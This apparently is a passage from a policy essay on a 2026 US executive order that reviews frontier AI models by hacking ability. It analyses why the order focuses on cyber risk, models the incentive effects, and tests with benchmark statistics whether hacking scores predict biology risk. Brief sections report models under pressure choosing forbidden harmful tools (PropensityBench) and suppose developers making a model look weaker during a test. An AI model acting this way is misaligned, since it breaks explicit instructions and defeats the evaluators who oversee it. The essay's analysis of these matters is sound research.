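Mythos Preview fits most of this. Officials and newspaper readers learned about the model at about the same time, through Anthropic's announcement in April. The announcement revealed possible harm without causing any, and the people at risk, those who run the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids, were easy to name. Will LaRivee, writing in the same Atlantic Council collection as deBlanc-Knowles, thought Mythos and similar demonstrations had helped galvanize the administration.

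The theory is weakest where it assumes a sudden change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the big developers, holds in *The AI Security Landscape* that today's hacking abilities follow a longstanding trendline and were not an unexpected jump. The Forum's members have an interest in calm, and Epoch AI did put Mythos about seven months ahead of trend, but seven months is hardly a sudden leap. The theory can probably survive this, because it needs officials to be surprised, and an official who had never looked at the trend would have learned of several years of growth in one briefing.

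A more serious worry is that nobody can identify a focusing event in advance. DeLeo and colleagues stress that many disasters change nothing. School shootings in the United States repeatedly seize attention but seldom change policy. If researchers identify the causes only after seeing the effects, the theory can explain almost anything, so it needs to be tested on a case where it could have failed.

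A different event came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to hacks by rogue models. The proposal anchored on a different danger, loss of control, as the theory would predict. Earlier disasters had similar effects. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to a law about oil spills, and the attacks of 11 September changed aviation security. The 2023 order and California's SB 53, which were not prompted by an event like Mythos, each covered several dangers. All these cases fit the theory, but there are only a handful of them, and the sponsors of the kill switch bill may have already held their views.

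If the explanation is right, a regime that waits for events will lean toward dangers that can be demonstrated without killing anybody, and biological risk will get less attention. Birkland observed, in a passage that DeLeo and colleagues quote, that public health problems "become known slowly", as indicators accumulate. In their analysis, even COVID-19 dominated the agenda of Congress without meeting the definition of a focusing event, and by early 2021 governments had not drawn lessons from it that they could apply to the next such hazard. If a model became steadily more useful to someone growing a pathogen, the evidence would be rising test scores. A company can demonstrate a model's hacking ability harmlessly by finding an old flaw and getting it fixed, but it has no comparable way to demonstrate help with anthrax.

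### Something to measure and someone to measure it

Perhaps officials picked hacking because they could test for it. A tester can give a model a computer with a known weakness and see whether the model gets in. The test requires no dangerous biological material, and the result is usually clear. To learn whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, a tester eventually needs novices and a laboratory.

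Specialists are less confident about the hacking tests than this suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, in a separate report on cyber thresholds, calls it "inherently difficult" to say when such abilities pose an extreme risk, since defenses keep changing and attackers and defenders use the same skills. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects government testers and developers to disagree about how severe a newly found vulnerability is. Vinh Nguyen writes in a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations (Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*) that a model can look unremarkable in isolated testing but become a potent cyber tool once someone builds it into an autonomous system.

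None of that refutes the explanation, which only requires hacking to be easier to measure than biology. The sequence of events is stronger evidence against it. The order gave three departments 60 days to build a benchmark, so the White House had chosen the domain before it had the benchmark. And if convenience had been the deciding factor, the White House could have copied California's compute threshold.

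The government did at least have people who worked on hacking, at the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Nextgov's *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says* (2026) reported that in April the director, Sean Cairncross, was already expecting more executive orders on cybersecurity. He called Mythos the model everyone was talking about, but added that AI capabilities were growing more sophisticated generally. On this account, a series of cyber orders was already under way, and Mythos became the subject of one of them.

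However, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, also existed and had a wider remit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes Commerce fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. Matthew Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the Treasury got a large operational role although CISA was the more obvious choice, and suggests that the Treasury may be one of the few places with capacity left after cuts to the federal cyber workforce. This looks more like the result of a contest than a search for the best-qualified office. Only the drafts could show whether the NSA got the job because the White House had already decided that the problem was hacking, or whether the White House came to define the problem as hacking because the security agencies won.

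Whichever came first, the arrangement may last. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory review backed by penalties. The bill would leave that review with the NSA, according to Faegre Drinker.

### A rule that the objectors would accept

A narrow rule may have been the only kind the president would sign. David Sacks, formerly his adviser on AI, objected to the first draft but praised the 30-day version as "a game changer", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Officials had earlier discussed making government approval compulsory. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an administration that felt it had to do something, "no matter how timid", but had otherwise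 barely changed its approach.

So the rule had to be light. It is less clear that it had to cover only one domain, because the bargaining reported in the press was about the number of days. One piece of evidence that it did is Sacks's statement that the people in his discussions had agreed the order would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", with Mythos as his example (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). The number of models under review was evidently part of the deal, and covering only one domain keeps that number down.

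The September accord is evidence against this explanation. The six companies accepted a longer list of dangers once they could do the checking themselves, so they seem to object more to government review than to the number of dangers covered.

The event best explains why Washington focused on hacking and acted in 2026, while the need for agreement explains why the rule was so light. The available tests and agencies made that focus easier, but they would have suited a wider regime nearly as well.

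### The case for a narrow trigger

There are serious arguments for the narrow trigger, even if it arose by accident, and few of them depend on hacking being the only danger.

Sacks argued that reviewing every new model would burden developers, who release new versions constantly. Most versions differ little from the one before, and he gave the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 as an example of a change that should not trigger a review. The White House science office added that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", a reasonable fear about an agency that could hold up any new system for producing text. Sacks argued that with a high threshold for review and a 30-day limit, companies could take part without delaying a release. He also rejected the comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve a new drug before anyone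 may sell it.

Testers are also scarce, which favors a narrow trigger. If a hypothetical government team can complete 12 thorough examinations a year, each covering one danger, it can check 12 models for hacking or three models for four dangers each. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubts that government evaluators alone can keep up with the volume and speed of new models. He also points out that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies give them (Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*).

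Hacking is also a danger that a month's warning can help defenders address. Ferren reads the order as an attempt to give them time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. Thirty days is enough to patch a good deal of software, but nowhere near enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Ferren is cautious even about the patching, since school districts and water plants often fail to install the fixes they already have. But early access has a clear purpose against hacking that it would lack in most other domains.

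Another reason to focus on one domain is urgency. Nitansha Bansal, another contributor to the Atlantic Council collection, thinks the administration is right to concentrate on hacking because the risks are more immediate and bear directly on national security. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system, also called cyber risk the most immediate concern in a letter to finance ministers in August. But Bailey was writing about banks, and no one would expect a banking regulator to rank biological threats first.

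Sacks doesn't seem to want a bigger regime later. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). Others who welcomed the order see it as a beginning. Nguyen calls the classified benchmark and the reviews some of the first exercises in a skill that the national security agencies lack and will need for decades. The agencies can learn that skill more easily by working on one danger than on five.

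### What the critics say it leaves out

Nguyen, also a critic, argues that if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, "genuinely dangerous capabilities ship without evaluation", and if it is too broad, reviews take up all the time of the few people able to do them. Nguyen proposes reading the definition to cover whole systems, including their software and data, that perform at the state of the art in any field relevant to national security, including scientific reasoning and autonomous operation as well as hacking.

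This exposes a gap in the argument from scarcity, because a regime can limit its workload either by covering few domains or by setting a high threshold in each. Sacks's example supports the high threshold. Officials could check four domains and still review only models that make a step-change in at least one. The extra work would depend on how often a model makes a step-change in biology without also making one in hacking. If that rarely happens, a wider trigger would add little work, but it would also catch little that the narrow one missed.

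The order also leaves out the step-change idea and uses a threshold instead. Once ordinary releases pass a fixed threshold, every later model of the same strength counts as covered, even if it barely improves on the one before. The NSA would have to keep raising the threshold, which is secret, to produce the regime that Sacks describes.

Bearman calls the focus on hacking "understandable" but wants the designation to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and models that speed up AI research. Otherwise the government may not see those risks until they materialize. Joe O'Brien, also of IAPS, would include models that a company doesn't plan to release. A hacking score also doesn't measure how well a developer guards its weights against theft, and someone who steals a model can use it without any of the restrictions its developer put on users.

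Even admirers of the order sometimes credit it with more than it contains. Kit Conklin, in the Atlantic Council collection, praises it for striking the right balance and lists weapons of mass destruction among the dangers that frontier models are starting to pose, but the order's trigger does not test for that danger.

Fidler and Kristoffersen's warning that "cybersecurity" can stand in for hard policy choices applies here too. The word suggests a ready remedy, finding the flaw and patching it, which has no obvious counterpart for a model that can change a voter's mind or deceive its own developer. Someone still has to decide how much of those risks to accept and who should bear them, and a hacking benchmark doesn't help with either decision.

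### When a reward covers only part of the job

If the trigger works and developers put more effort into the dangers of hacking, their work on biological dangers could suffer or benefit. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard way to think about this, using the case of an employer who can measure only part of what a worker does.

Their opening example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may work harder, but may also drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity or clear writing. (They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 got caught giving pupils answers to the statewide test. A classified benchmark does have something to be said for it.)

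In the formal version, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. Pay rises linearly with measured performance, and the cost to the worker depends on all the efforts together. The worker adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. The effect on an unrewarded task then depends on the cross-partial derivative of the cost function, which measures how much extra work on the first task raises the cost of extra work on the second. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes and rewarding one draws effort away from the other; if it is negative, they are complements and rewarding one increases effort on both.

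One of their results concerns a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care. If the job is worthless without care, and attention to punctuality reduces attention to care by the same amount, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. This assumes the builder will do some work without a bonus, as most people will.

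### A worked example

Let a developer put effort c into cyber safety and effort b into biological safety. It values each unit of either at 1, for the sake of its reputation, its customers or its conscience. The government's attention adds a reward r for each unit of cyber effort. The cost of the work is ½(c² + b² + 2gcb), where g, between −1 and 1, is the cross-partial derivative. The developer therefore maximizes

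(1 + r)c + b − ½(c² + b² + 2gcb).

Setting the derivative with respect to each effort to zero gives two conditions:

c = 1 + r − gb

b = 1 − gc

Substituting the first into the second gives b = 1 − g(1 + r) + g²b, and so

b = (1 − g(1 + r)) / (1 − g²).

The same steps give c = (1 + r − g) / (1 − g²). The table shows the results for three values of g.

| Reward r | g = 0.5: cyber, biology | g = 0: cyber, biology | g = −0.5: cyber, biology |
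|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33, 0.33 | 1.5, 1.0 | 2.67, 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.0, 0 | 2.0, 1.0 | 3.33, 2.67 |

When g is 0.5, a reward of 0.5 halves the developer's work on biology and a reward of 1 ends it, even though the developer cares about biology as much as before. Total effort still rises from 1.33 to 2, so the company could truthfully report that it was putting more effort into safety than before. When g is −0.5, the same rewards raise effort on biology from 2 to 2.33 and 2.67, respectively.

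The strength of the competition matters as much as its direction. When g is positive, effort on biology falls to zero once the reward r reaches 1/g − 1, which is 0.25 at g = 0.8 and 4 at g = 0.2.

The model also suggests how much the government should reward cyber effort. Suppose the public gains v from each unit of cyber effort and w from each unit of biology effort, on top of what the developer gains. If officials can measure cyber effort without error and biology effort not at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes r = v − gw. When g is 0.5 and v and w are both 1, the best reward is 0.5, half the public's gain from cyber effort. If w is 2 instead, the best reward is zero. When g is −0.5 and v and w are both 1, it is 1.5, because rewarding cyber effort also increases biology effort.

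### What g means in a laboratory

Inside an AI company, g is positive wherever the two kinds of work share a fixed resource. The number of weeks before a launch is fixed. In the short run, so are the number of people who can design a good test and the computing power set aside for running tests. If a government review takes up the safety team's last month before launch, each extra day on biology means working longer hours or delaying the launch.

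It is negative where work done for one danger makes the other cheaper to handle. A classifier that screens conversations for hacking requests needs software to intercept them, staff to review the flagged ones and a process for banning accounts. Once these exist, adding a category for pathogens costs much less than starting from scratch. Protecting the weights from theft also helps regardless of what the thief wanted the model for. For some work it is close to zero, since a virologist writing test questions and a hacker probing a network can do little to help each other and compete for few of the same resources.

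So a single company probably has several values of g at once, and they can change. For example, a company whose staff numbers are fixed this month can choose to hire more people next year.

Companies can also alter g deliberately. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer does best to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong rewards for the measurable tasks don't draw effort away from the rest. A developer could do this by giving a biology team its own budget and its own time before launch. But Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up tasks, and the time before a launch is hard to divide between teams.

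Alternatively, a regulator can reward biology effort too. In the worked example, a biology reward of g times r keeps biology effort where it was, so at g = 0.5 it only has to be half the size of the cyber reward. California's reporting duties and the European rules may already do something similar. The regulator still has to be able to observe the work it rewards, so the measurement problem remains.

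### Where the model fits badly

The largest mismatch is that the incentive model rewards effort, while the June order selects AI models by ability. A covered model gets a month of government scrutiny, which few companies would see as a reward. The reward r therefore has to stand for something looser, such as a quick release, good relations with officials and a smaller chance of the export controls that hit Anthropic in June. These benefits may be worth a lot, but nobody has measured r. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system, despite the word "voluntary". Warner's bill would increase r by adding penalties.

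A trigger based on ability also allows responses that the example leaves out. A developer might make its model worse at hacking to stay under the threshold, or make it look worse during the test. Because the consequences change abruptly at the threshold, they may give a company just below it a strong incentive to respond and a company far below it none. The linear reward in the incentive model does not capture this difference.

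The example also fixes the value of biology work at 1, although government interest in one danger might make executives more worried about the others, or persuade them that the others are unimportant. It measures effort rather than safety, so a month of badly designed testing counts as much as a month of good testing. And the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from ordinary business. Electronics firms, for instance, tend to employ their own sales staff rather than independent agents on commission when individual sales are hard to measure. That supports the general idea, but AI developers facing a security agency are in a very different position from salespeople.

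The exact figures in the table therefore deserve little weight. The sign of g deserves more, because it gives a prediction that published test results could contradict. If a cyber trigger is shifting effort toward cyber, biology tests that compete with cyber tests for time in the last weeks before a launch should become less thorough, while safeguards that serve both domains should hold steady or improve.

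## Benchmark statistics: does ability in one domain predict ability in another?

If every model that was dangerous in biology were also among the best at hacking when it was released, a hacking test would catch them all, and the narrow trigger would miss none of them. The earlier example of a model that is mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at virology assumed that such a model can exist. Researchers have plenty of data on how closely AI abilities correlate, but most of it concerns mathematics, coding and exam questions, and very little covers hacking and biology in the same models.

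### Comparing two rankings

Federal testers at CAISI have published scores for seven models on a range of benchmarks, two of which come fairly close to the relevant comparison. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can break into web applications with known flaws. GPQA tests general scientific ability, rather than knowledge of weapons, through graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

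| Model | CVE-Bench (hacking) | Rank | GPQA (science) | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.6% | 2 | 86.9% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 66.7% | 1 | 78.8% | 5 | 16 |
| C | 42.2% | 4 | 71.2% | 7 | 9 |
| D | 50.5% | 3 | 83.8% | 2 | 1 |
| E | 36.7% | 5 | 79.3% | 4 | 1 |
| F | 36.0% | 6 | 81.3% | 3 | 9 |
| G | 26.7% | 7 | 72.6% | 6 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two such rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 38 and n is 7, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 38)/(7 × 48), or 0.32. Analysts often prefer ranks to raw scores because scores bunch together once models approach a benchmark's maximum.

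A correlation of 0.32 is weak. Model F ranks third in science but sixth at hacking, so a trigger that picked out the three models that are best at hacking would miss it.

But the answer depends heavily on which tests one compares. MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, correlates with CVE-Bench at 0.78. Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems, correlates at 0.79 with CVE-Bench, the other hacking test, but at only 0.18 with GPQA. CVE-Bench correlates most strongly with SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software engineering, at 0.89, which makes sense because breaking software and fixing it take many of the same skills. All these figures are imprecise because they come from only seven models. The 95% range around 0.32, for example, runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.9, which is most of the possible range.

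### Larger samples of ordinary subjects

Broader collections of benchmarks give steadier numbers but leave out the dangerous domains. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks (15 according to its notes on method), chosen so that every pair shared at least five models. The median correlation was 0.73. When Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as its rank on one in the same category.

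Such figures suggest that one underlying quantity drives most scores, and principal component analysis is the usual way to look for it. An analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescales the columns to have the same spread. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the first component accounts for a large share of the total variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight, psychologists call it a general factor. In human intelligence tests, it typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance.

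The first component's share of the variance depends on the correlations between benchmarks. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With four benchmarks, that is 92.5% when r = 0.9 and still 25% when the benchmarks are unrelated. A large first component therefore reflects the fact that scores rise together but doesn't explain why they do.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight. The second component is barely distinguishable from what random data of the same shape would produce. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.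 The five highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title. Epoch estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which probably makes the shared pattern look a little more consistent than it is.

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac applied a related technique to 591 models and 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance (recounted in Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

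Krakauer, at the Santa Fe Institute, then asked whether the general factor has been stable. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, with many gaps. For four benchmarks (one of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of programming) Krakauer ran the analysis separately for each period:

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
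| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as specialization. Before 2024, developers mostly made models bigger, and all their abilities improved together. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then improved more on hard mathematics than on recall. If this interpretation is right and the trend has continued, a hacking score is now a weaker predictor of other abilities than it was in 2023.

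The last row covers only four models, though, and Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few to confirm a second factor. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance regardless of the scores, so 64% is hard to interpret. Saturation could also produce the fall. By late 2024 the best models were close to the maximum on several of these tests, and once every model scores about 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise. The specialization may well be real, but this is weak evidence for it.

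### What release dates do to a correlation

Scores on different AI benchmarks can correlate strongly just because the models tested vary widely in overall ability. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary across children aged 3 to 15 because both grow with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, a window narrow enough that rankings can differ from one benchmark to another.

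A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ability in every subject rises by 10 points a year across the industry, and individual models scatter around that trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently in each subject. A model that is unusually good at hacking for its release date is then no more likely than any other to be unusually good at biology. The correlation between hacking and biology scores is the variance due to release dates divided by the total variance.

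If the models' dates are spread evenly over six years, the date variance is 300 and the scatter adds 25, so the correlation is 300/325, or 0.92. If they are spread over a single year, the correlation drops to 0.25 solely because the date variance falls to 8.3.

Both numbers are correct, but they suit different questions. The higher one would help an official predict whether models in 2028 will beat those of 2024 at both biology and hacking. A trigger has to sort models released within months of each other, sending only some to the NSA, so the lower number is the relevant one there. Epoch's 0.73 lies between the two, and it is unclear how much of it is due to release dates.

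Size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), used results from a public leaderboard of open models. Standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which appeared to be a proxy for model size. When Kearns explicitly included size in the statistical model, that factor disappeared, and the new statistical model predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a rival method based on scaling laws.

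The correlation is still real. Bigger models are better at most things, which supports triggers based on training compute. But the models that regulators worry about are all very large. Their sizes vary much less than those on a leaderboard that ranges from small hobbyist models to large ones, so size should predict less about their abilities.

### Hazardous knowledge

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to connect general ability with dangerous knowledge. It tested whether benchmarks presented as safety measures capture anything separate from ability. Each model received a general capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. This component accounted for about 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

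One of those benchmarks used multiple-choice questions to test knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Models with higher general scores did considerably better on it. This is the strongest support for the idea that one good test could stand in for others, at least for knowledge. However, the models ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, so size alone would have produced much of the correlation. Knowledge also doesn't guarantee practical skill, since someone who can pass an exam on viruses may still be unable to grow one.

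Even within a single domain, different measures of danger may correlate only weakly to moderately. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found this when they tested 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology on their knowledge of hazardous subjects, how well they resisted repeated attempts to get round their refusals, and how usable their answers were once they complied. Knowledge rose with each new generation in every family of models, while resistance to misuse changed in different directions across families. A biology exam therefore seems an imperfect guide to biological misuse, and a hacking test is unlikely to be a better one.

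### Where Mythos's hacking ability came from

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on them all at once because customers want models that do everything. Epoch thinks the Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

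A hacking trigger would work well in the deep world, because a model cannot get far ahead in biology there without also getting better at hacking. In the contingent world, whether the trigger works depends on what developers choose to work on, which could change next year.

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview seems to fit the deep world. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". When given flaws that Anthropic had already found in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

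Outside benchmarks gave similar results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview took full control of the targeted program for 21 of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. No other model in the same setup did so for any of them. On a larger set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw 157 times within two hours, compared with 15 times for Opus 4.6.

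A leap that abrupt can still be a by-product of general improvement, because an exploit is a chain of steps and small gains at each step compound. If an attack takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the attack in 0.6% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. A moderate improvement in general reliability can therefore take a model from almost always failing to being dangerous within one release.

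The general scores are compatible with this. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend on an index of about 15 hacking benchmarks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The model also jumped on Epoch's general index. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The baselines differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but hacking does not seem to have improved far more than the model's other abilities.

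The blog essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) offers a rival explanation. It treats the improvement as real but raises the suspicion that it came from heavy, deliberate reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, rather than from a research breakthrough or a larger model. The two explanations are less different than they seem, since a company can include thousands of security problems in a general training mix without regarding that as training a model to hack. Distinguishing them would require training the same model twice, with and without the security material. In October a Chinese company described roughly that experiment.

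### Removing the hacking material

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of its open model Kimi K3, on 23 October 2026. During development, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as general training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. Because it could not recall an open model once released, the company removed both kinds of material before release and kept the general coding tasks.

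It then ran an in-house hacking test on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the target run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
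| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The uncut version scored 57.2 points higher than K3. Removing the security material lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. This probably understates the effect, because percentage differences shrink near the top of a scale. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and on a log-odds scale, which corrects for the shrinkage, the removal reversed a little over a quarter of the gain.

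Most of the improvement remained without the material that taught hacking directly, which supports Anthropic's account. Some of it was lost, though, so hacking ability is not purely a by-product. The split is approximate because Moonshot's filter may have missed relevant material, since a lot of ordinary programming work involves finding out why software crashes. Neither Maier nor Constantin gives a with-and-without comparison for coding or biology, so it isn't clear what else the model lost. The finished version scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't have lost much coding ability.

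Even a modest effect is awkward for a single-domain trigger. A hypothetical threshold at 85% on Moonshot's test would cover the uncut model and exempt the released one, though both would presumably contain the same amount of information about viruses. Moonshot cut the material to limit misuse, and the American framework exempts open models anyway, but a developer of closed models could make the same cut to avoid a review.

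Kimi K3, the predecessor, is also the closest thing to a natural example of uneven ability. When it came out in July, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* described its overall level as close to that of the world's leading closed models. This claim should be discounted somewhat, because city governments like to praise local companies. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI then jointly tested K3's hacking ability and found it well behind the leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On the same 41 browser flaws that Mythos Preview had faced, K3 never took full control, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading models.

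A trigger set at the level of the models best at hacking would have missed K3, regardless of its ability in biology. The gap may not have lasted, since K3.1 Pro solved four-fifths of Moonshot's own hacking test three months later. That test differs from the British and American ones, so the result doesn't prove that K3.1 Pro caught up. But models may often be uneven for a few months and rarely for longer, because the next round of training tends to improve the abilities that the last one left weak.

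### Ability and conduct

Loss of control depends on what a model can do and also on its propensity, meaning what it is inclined to do when it has the chance. The general factor seems to be of little help in predicting propensity.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated jobs in hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying or spreading itself). Each job comes with two tools for finishing it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message that attributes the failure to the underlying system, not the model. As the model receives increasingly urgent messages about deadlines, money or scarce resources, it can keep trying the safe tool or use the harmful one. The harmful tool carries out the whole task, so a model can choose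 it in a job involving a virus without any skill in virology.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each under six kinds of pressure, for 5,874 tasks. Among the models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest propensity score under pressure, at 79%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest, though both were among the strongest models of their day. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a bland one, although the warnings about the tool's consequences were the same. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from a model's propensity for unsafe choices.

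The setup is artificial, since in real work the safe route seldom fails every time, and all these models are more than a year old. Newer models might behave better, or might recognize the test. But a low correlation is to be expected, because developers get ability and good conduct from different kinds of training, and two companies with equally able models can put very different effort into the second. A regime that examines only the models best at hacking would be choosing almost at random with respect to how they behave.

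### How many models a hacking test would miss

No study gives a reliable estimate of the correlation between hacking ability and biology ability among current frontier models, but we can still work out what a given correlation would imply.

Suppose that the hacking and biology scores of all models released in a year are jointly normal, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at 0.7, close to Epoch's median for ordinary benchmarks. In either domain, a model is in the top 10% if it scores above 1.28 and in the top 30% if it scores above 0.52.

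Among models with a biology score of y, hacking scores are normally distributed with an average of 0.7y and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.714. The average biology score within the top tenth is 1.755. A model with that score has an expected hacking score of 0.7 × 1.755, or 1.23. The trigger requires 1.28, so the model has about a 47% chance of reaching it.

Doing this properly means averaging over every biology score in the top tenth. If a is the hacking cutoff, φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the proportion of it that lies below x, the share of top-tenth biology models that the trigger catches is

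(1/0.1) × ∫ φ(y) Φ((0.7y − a)/0.714) dy, with y running from 1.28 upwards.

The answer is 47% with a = 1.28, the same as for the typical model, and 82% with a = 0.52. The table gives the results for other correlations.

| Correlation | Caught by a trigger at the top tenth for hacking | Caught by a trigger at the top 30% for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 65% |
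| 0.7 | 47% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 98% |

If 100 new models come out in a year, ten of them are in the top tenth for biology. At a correlation of 0.7, a hacking trigger that covers ten models catches about five of those ten. To catch eight, it has to cover 30 models, which is three times the work. Even at a correlation of 0.9, higher than almost any in the data, a trigger that covers ten models misses three of the ten.

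The most important assumption is the correlation of 0.7. It comes from subjects like mathematics and coding, and it is inflated by differences in release date, so it may be lower among models released around the same time. However, the underlying abilities may be more closely linked than the scores suggest, because noise in the benchmarks lowers measured correlations. The formula calls for a Pearson correlation, but using a rank correlation makes hardly any difference, since a rank correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.72.

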